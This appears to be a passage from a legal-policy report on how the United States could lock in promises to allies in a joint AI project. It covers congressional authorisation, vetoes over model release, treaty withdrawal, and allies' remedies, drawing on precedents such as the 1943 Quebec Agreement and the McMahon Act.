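Congress could authorise the US to join before or after the negotiations. In 1945 it authorised membership of the IMF and World Bank after seeing their finished articles, while in 1962 it authorised cooperation without knowing what Intelsat would look like. The 1945 approach suits the charter better, because members of Congress will want to know who can block which decisions before they vote. Smaller arrangements, such as adding a data centre in Australia, could follow the section 123 procedure, under which they would be submitted to Congress and wait for a fixed period before taking effect.

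If Congress wants the department to keep the civilian models, the second clause has to change to make the allies' consent a condition on the department's power to release a model, as in the tobacco-market case, *Currin v. Wallace*. The clause would list the grounds on which the allies could refuse and set a deadline for their decision. This arrangement is riskier than giving the models to a separate body. The allies would have to accept a right to recommend decisions instead of voting seats on the department's board.

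The export clause has to cover two regimes. For civilian models, Congress could promise that members will keep their current licence-free access while they belong to the project, whatever new rules the Commerce Department writes. For military models, which stay outside the body, the clause would only let the Energy or Defense Department send a copy to Germany or Japan under an authorised programme. Congress would probably require advance notice of such transfers, as it does for large arms sales.

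Exempting the whole project from the nuclear secrecy rules too would deal with the uncertainty about what a science model will be able to work out, but it would leave a gap in the Atomic Energy Act for countries that have never had access to weapon designs. A safer clause would let the Secretary hold back a model for a short, fixed period while American specialists tested it for weapons information. The allies would have to trust those specialists, so they might ask for a British scientist with the right clearance to observe the tests.

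The law would also need a clause on lawsuits. The Bretton Woods Act sends cases by or against the IMF and World Bank to federal courts, even if they begin in a state court. A general 1945 law also lets the President give immunities to an international organisation that the United States has joined through a treaty or an Act. But the Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that this law gives organisations only the immunity that foreign governments have, which doesn't cover much of an organisation's commercial activity. A body that licensed models to companies could therefore be sued over harm the models caused, so its members should agree beforehand on who would pay.

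Congress could authorise a list of arbitrators for disputes among the members and form a panel when a case came up. The Justice Department approved a similar list in 1900. The Attorney General reasoned that people on it held no federal office, since they might never hear a case and would be serving the countries that chose them.

The exit clause has to deal with the agreement and the statute separately. The Office of Legal Counsel advised in *Authority to Withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement* (2018) that if Congress approves an agreement containing an exit procedure and does not limit its use, the President can invoke that procedure without returning to Congress. But leaving the agreement does not automatically end the statute that carries it out. Without a clause ending the statute's powers, the United States might leave the project while the statute still exempted Germany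 from arms licensing. Congress should state which powers end on withdrawal and which continue, such as the power to refund Japan's unspent money.

### Limits that no statute can remove

Congress cannot make the AI body independent of the government just by declaring it so. In 2002, Congress created a board to oversee company auditors and specified that its members were not government officials. The Supreme Court still treated the board as part of the government in *Free Enterprise Fund* (2010), where both sides accepted that it was. A court could treat the AI body the same way if its directors were in practice giving orders to the Energy Department, and no statute can let a foreign government appoint a federal officer.

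Congress also cannot keep a veto for itself. A clause modelled on section 286c is valid because it returns the decision to Congress as ordinary legislation, which must pass both houses and go to the President to sign or veto. A rule that one committee must approve each release of weights would fail under *Chadha*. Putting legislators on the board would also fail. Congress tried something close to that when it made the lease of the Washington airports depend on a review board of nine members of Congress who could veto the airport authority's decisions. The Supreme Court struck down the arrangement in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's 1996 memorandum says Congress can control how the executive carries out a law "only indirectly", by passing another law.

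Congress's power to tell the American director what to say has limits. In 1945 Congress directed the US representatives to ask the IMF whether its money could pay for things such as armaments, and to propose an amendment forbidding such uses if it could. Presidents have since objected to similar instructions. When President Obama signed a spending law in 2009, he said he would not treat its directions about negotiations at the IMF and World Bank as limiting his conduct of diplomacy. Congress has a stronger legal claim when it forbids a vote that would commit American money than when it requires the director to argue for a policy.

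A statute also probably could not let an ally stop the President from using an American military model in a war. Leaving military models out of the joint body avoids most of that problem, but in an emergency a President might still want to use the body's best science model for defence. The charter should state whether the United States may do so, and the allies should expect that a President who thought the country was in danger might not wait for their approval.

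Private laboratories would keep their Fourth Amendment rights and any constitutional claim to payment for disclosed trade secrets. Laboratories that join by contract would settle most of this by negotiating the price.

Congress can limit the effect of a court ruling that one clause is invalid. It could provide that the rest of the Act stays in force and that any allied vote a court strikes down becomes a recommendation to the Secretary of Energy, much as it did for the NAFTA trade panels. The allies should ask for protection in the same clause, such as a right to suspend payments or take back their chips if their vote is no longer binding.

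## How long would an American promise last?

Congress can repeal any law it passes for the project, and a later President may withdraw from the underlying agreement. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States gave Britain a veto over American use of the atomic bomb, which Britain kept for less than four and a half years.

### The Quebec Agreement

President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on 19 August 1943. British scientists had concluded early in the war that an atomic bomb was practical, and the United States had the money and factories to build one. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and each needed the other's consent before using it against third parties or giving them information about it. Because the United States was bearing most of the cost, Churchill let the President decide what commercial benefits Britain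 would get after the war.

A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian agreed on the programme of work, allocated scarce materials and settled questions about what the agreement meant. The committee worked "subject to the control of the respective Governments". The agreement had no expiry date and no procedure for leaving.

The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that on 4 July 1945 a British field marshal told the committee that his government consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan. Nobody knows whether the United States would have respected a refusal.

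Roosevelt made this agreement without the Senate or Congress, so in American terms it was a sole executive agreement. Churchill told the British Parliament on 13 April 1954 that the subject was too secret for ratification to arise in either country, but that the agreement was still "a solemn, formal, and official agreement" (Hansard, 1954). The British War Cabinet seems to have known only that some agreement existed. In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill made a second secret promise, that full collaboration would continue after the defeat of Japan "unless and until terminated by joint agreement" (*The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, 1944). "Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the bomb project.

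#### What the 1946 Act did

By August 1945 Roosevelt was dead and Churchill was out of office. That November their successors, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum with the Canadian prime minister calling for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help with its own plutonium plant. According to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history of the partnership, Truman replied that he had understood the phrase to cover only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. The partnership was already in trouble when Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, which made most of the promised sharing illegal.

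When Congress passed the McMahon Act, it did not know that the law conflicted with an existing promise. It learned of the Quebec Agreement only in 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013). In January 1952 Churchill showed the text of the agreement to Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor. By Churchill's account in Hansard, McMahon replied, "If we had seen this agreement there would have been no MacMahon Act." McMahon later said publicly that his committee had not known about the agreements when it wrote the law.

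Earlier disclosure might have saved some of the sharing, but probably not the veto, because the senators who learned of the veto in 1947 wanted to get rid of it.

#### How Britain lost its veto

The 1946 Act stopped Americans from giving Britain information, but it left in place the President's promise to get British consent before using the bomb. Britain therefore kept its veto for another seventeen months.

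In November 1947 Congress was about to consider the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that Britain badly needed. Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper discussed the Quebec Agreement with the Secretary of Defense and with Robert Lovett, the second most senior official at the State Department. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records Vandenberg's warning that he would have to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the department did not achieve its aims, which included scrapping the veto. The department did not want to trade aid for uranium, according to its *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), but Lovett told his colleagues that Congress might force the issue if the talks failed.

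The talks opened on 10 December. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947) show that Lovett proposed setting aside the wartime agreements and recording the result informally. The British had arrived with orders not to give up any of their roughly 3,200 tons of uranium. By 7 January 1948 they had agreed to ship most of it out of Britain, to let the United States have everything the Belgian Congo mined for two years, and to end the veto. In return, the United States agreed to exchange information with them in nine areas.

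Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress's atomic energy committee that the information exchange seemed "heavily loaded in our favor". The new arrangement was a *modus vivendi*, an informal, temporary understanding, and his lawyers had told him it did not need the Senate's consent. The President had created the veto without Congress and could end it the same way. Ending it broke no promise, because Britain had agreed.

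In December 1950, Attlee tried to regain some say over the use of the bomb after Truman's remarks at a press conference suggested he might use it in the Korean War. *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)* (1950) records that Truman promised not to consider using it without consulting Britain, but refused to put this in writing. The next day his advisers drafted a weaker public statement, saying only that he wished to keep the Prime Minister informed. American officials then asked the British to delete the original promise from their minutes. The British removed it from the copy they gave the Americans but kept it in their own files. An ally that accepts an informal promise of consultation on AI should at least get it in writing.

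According to Hansard for 8 April 1954, Churchill also told the Commons that he would have regarded the veto as covering the hydrogen bomb, though nobody in 1943 knew whether such a weapon was possible. The United States might well have disagreed. An agreement on AI should therefore specify whether a veto over one model also covers its successors.

### When Congress changes its mind

In US law, a treaty and an Act of Congress have equal rank, so the later one prevails if they conflict. The usual authority is *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). The United States had promised by treaty to charge no higher duties on goods from the Dominican Republic than on similar goods from elsewhere. Hawaiian sugar entered duty-free under a separate treaty, and a firm of New York importers wanted the same treatment for Dominican sugar. The Supreme Court held that the firm had to pay, because Congress had imposed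 the duty after the United States made the Dominican treaty. The Court said the Dominican Republic could complain to the President if it objected, but "the courts can afford no redress".

The same rule would apply to an AI agreement, whether the Senate or both houses had approved it. A later law ordering the release of a model would override Japan's veto, though international law would still bind the United States to its promise.

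Courts try to avoid reading a new law as overriding an earlier international agreement. In 1987 Congress banned offices of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) in the United States, although an agreement with the United Nations protected the PLO's mission in New York. A federal judge ruled the next year that Congress had not clearly intended to override the agreement, and the mission stayed open. A vague sentence in a spending bill might therefore leave an ally's veto intact, but no law can prevent a future Congress from explicitly overriding it.

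### When a President leaves

Over the past century, it has become normal for Presidents to withdraw from treaties without Congress's approval. They did not always claim this power. Congress declared the treaties with France no longer binding in 1798, and President Polk asked for its authorisation before ending an agreement with Britain over Oregon in 1846. The Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), in its 2018 opinion on leaving NAFTA, traces the change to 1899, when President McKinley ended parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland.

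The Supreme Court has never decided whether a president can end a treaty without congressional approval. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which allowed either side to leave on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. The D.C. Circuit ruled for Carter, but in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court set that decision aside and ordered the case dismissed. Four justices thought the question was political and not for judges. Justice Powell thought the case premature, because Congress as a whole had not challenged the President.

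The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel thinks a President can also leave agreements approved by statute, partly because Presidents have done so before without asking Congress. President Ford gave notice in 1975 that the United States would leave the International Labour Organization, and President Reagan did the same in 1983 with UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. Congress had approved membership of both, and neither President asked its permission to leave. The United States has since rejoined UNESCO twice, and is due to leave for the third time on 31 December 2026. An ally that joined an AI project with the United States would have to plan for similar reversals.

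#### The NATO law

Congress has tried to stop a President from unilaterally withdrawing from the North Atlantic Treaty. Section 1250A of the defence authorisation Act for 2024, which President Biden signed in December 2023, requires the consent of two thirds of the senators present or an Act of Congress before the President may withdraw. It also bars the use of federal money to support a withdrawal without that approval.

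No court seems to have tested the NATO law. Justice Powell's objection in *Goldwater*, that Congress had not taken a position, would no longer apply, and a President who withdrew anyway would be in the weakest of Justice Jackson's categories. But the executive branch might not accept the law. In 2018 OLC left open whether Congress can limit withdrawal. In 2020 it advised that Congress could not even make the President wait 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights. On that reasoning, OLC would probably reject the NATO law too. Anyone who sued would also need standing, which individual legislators usually lack.

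Congress could include a similar clause in the law for the example project. The clause would make a formal exit harder, but a President could keep the United States a member and do as little as possible, for example by leaving the American seat empty or by no longer sending new models to the joint body.

### What could an ally do after a breach?

If the United States released a model over Germany's veto without leaving the agreement, Germany would probably lose a suit in an American court. After *Medellín*, it would have to show that the promise was part of domestic law. It would also have to overcome sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue the United States without its consent.

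Germany tried something similar in March 1999, when it asked the Supreme Court to stop Arizona from executing Walter LaGrand, a German citizen whom the authorities had not told of his right to contact his consulate. The International Court of Justice had ordered the United States to do what it could to delay the execution. The Supreme Court refused to intervene, partly because the United States did not appear to have waived its immunity, and Arizona executed LaGrand that day. Two years later the international court ruled that the United States had broken its obligations.

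An ally that sues only for money has a slightly better chance. One federal law lets people sue the United States for breach of contract, but another (28 U.S.C. 1502) generally keeps claims that depend on a treaty out of the court that hears large contract cases. The ally would do better to put its chip sales or leases in an ordinary contract, separate from the international agreement. It could then win compensation for a breach, but not an order to stop using a model.

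#### Arbitration

Arbitration is more promising if the United States accepts it in advance. The Justice Department once thought that the Appointments Clause prevented the federal government from submitting to binding arbitration, because private arbitrators are not properly appointed officers. *Constitutional Limitations on Federal Government Participation in Binding Arbitration* (1995), an opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), rejected that view. OLC assumed that the parties would choose arbitrators case by case, and reasoned that arbitrators chosen this way do not hold federal offices. That conclusion should still hold under OLC's later definition of an officer.

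In its 1995 opinion, OLC said that other parts of the Constitution could still limit arbitration in particular cases, and that only Congress can waive the government's immunity. An Act of Congress should therefore authorize any arbitration clause in the example agreement and provide money to pay awards.

The United States has sometimes paid international awards it disagreed with. In 1917 it took over ships that American yards were building for Norwegian owners. In 1922 a tribunal in The Hague ordered it to pay about $12 million, and it paid the next year while protesting the reasoning. An ally whose chips the United States had seized could make a very similar claim. An order not to release a model would be much harder to enforce, especially if the United States had already published the weights.

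#### International remedies

Under international law, a state that breaks a binding agreement must stop the breach and repair the damage. It cannot use its own statutes as an excuse. A new President might argue that his predecessor had no authority to make the promise, but that works only if the predecessor obviously lacked authority and broke a fundamental rule of US law by making it.

The ally still needs a court with power over the United States. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it there, so an AI agreement would need its own clause sending disputes to that court or to arbitrators. If the United States ignored the court's judgment, the ally could take the matter to the UN Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

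Allies can also retaliate without going to court. If the United States seriously breaches the agreement, they can suspend their own duties under it, such as payments. International law also allows countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that respond proportionately to an earlier breach. A tribunal accepted their use between allies in 1978, after the United States threatened to stop some Air France flights because France had blocked a Pan Am service.

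Forethought lists several ways allies could press the United States to join an AI project, including refusing to supply the machines that make advanced chips. The Netherlands could make the same threat if the United States later broke its promise. Carrying out the threat would be costly for the Dutch manufacturer, and it would take effect slowly because the chips already in American data centres would keep running.

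### Which promises are hardest to undo?

The table compares promises by who can end them and what the ally has left afterward. In every row, applying these rules to an AI project is an inference.

| Promise | Who can undo it | What the ally has left |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken or non-binding promise | The President, at any time | A political complaint |
| Sole executive agreement | The President, or Congress by passing a conflicting law | A claim under international law, unless the exit followed the agreement's terms or the ally consented |
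| Treaty, or agreement approved by Congress | The President, by using its exit clause, or Congress by passing a conflicting law | The same claim, and possibly a statute that remains in force |
| The same, with a NATO-style clause | Congress, or two thirds of the Senate for a treaty. The President might claim that he can still leave alone | The same, plus a better chance that an American court will hear a challenge |
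| Allied consent written into a statute | Congress, by repealing it, unless a court strikes it down | Nothing, unless an international agreement contains the same right |
| A usable copy of the weights | Nobody, once the ally has it | A working model, which gradually becomes outdated |

A statute can protect an ally better than a treaty, because a statutory rule requiring Dutch consent can remain in force after the President withdraws from the agreement. The allies should check that the Act does not define them as "members" only while the agreement is in force. The NAFTA legislation contained a similar limit, so many of Canada's and Mexico's benefits would have ended with the agreement.

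#### Notice periods

A notice period gives everyone time to reconsider. In 1864, President Lincoln gave six months' notice to end an agreement with Britain on the Great Lakes, then withdrew the notice before the six months ended. President Obama gave notice to leave a Pacific tuna treaty in 2016 and withdrew it after further negotiations. A two-year notice period, like the International Labour Organization's, would also often include an election.

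During a notice period, the United States would still owe its partners everything it had promised, including vetoes. A President who thought a new model would decide a war might refuse to wait, so a long notice period is more useful for arrangements involving money, staff and data centres than for emergencies.

#### Weights and chips in allied hands

Forethought proposes dividing the key to the weights, but only "if technically feasible". This would make it harder for the United States to take over a model that is still encrypted. If the project decrypts the model in an American data centre to run it, the allies need hardware that stops the operators from copying the weights. The United States could also train the next model without dividing the key, so the plan works best if the allies have to approve each large training run.

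A complete copy of a model is more reliable than a promise, because the United States cannot take back a file on a British computer. Using the copy after the agreement ended might still break export law or the agreement itself. Knowledge is also hard to take back. British scientists who had worked on the American bomb helped build Britain's own, which was tested in October 1952. Allied engineers who learn how to train the project's models could likewise help build models at home, if their governments had enough chips.

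Chips on allied soil would give the allies something to bargain with, as uranium did for Britain in 1947, when the American bomb programme was short of it and Britain had far more than it was using. Yet Britain gave most of it up within a month, at a time when it needed American aid. Chips would give the allies even less leverage because they go out of date, and many of the replacements would need Washington's permission. The allies would have more leverage if they could buy enough chips elsewhere, or if the United States depended on them for something it could not quickly replace, such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

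Forethought's draft treaty is an interim arrangement that its members would replace within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then the United States might need its partners much less, as it did after the war. An ally that wants to keep its veto should ask for the interim terms to stay in force until every founding member has accepted the new ones.
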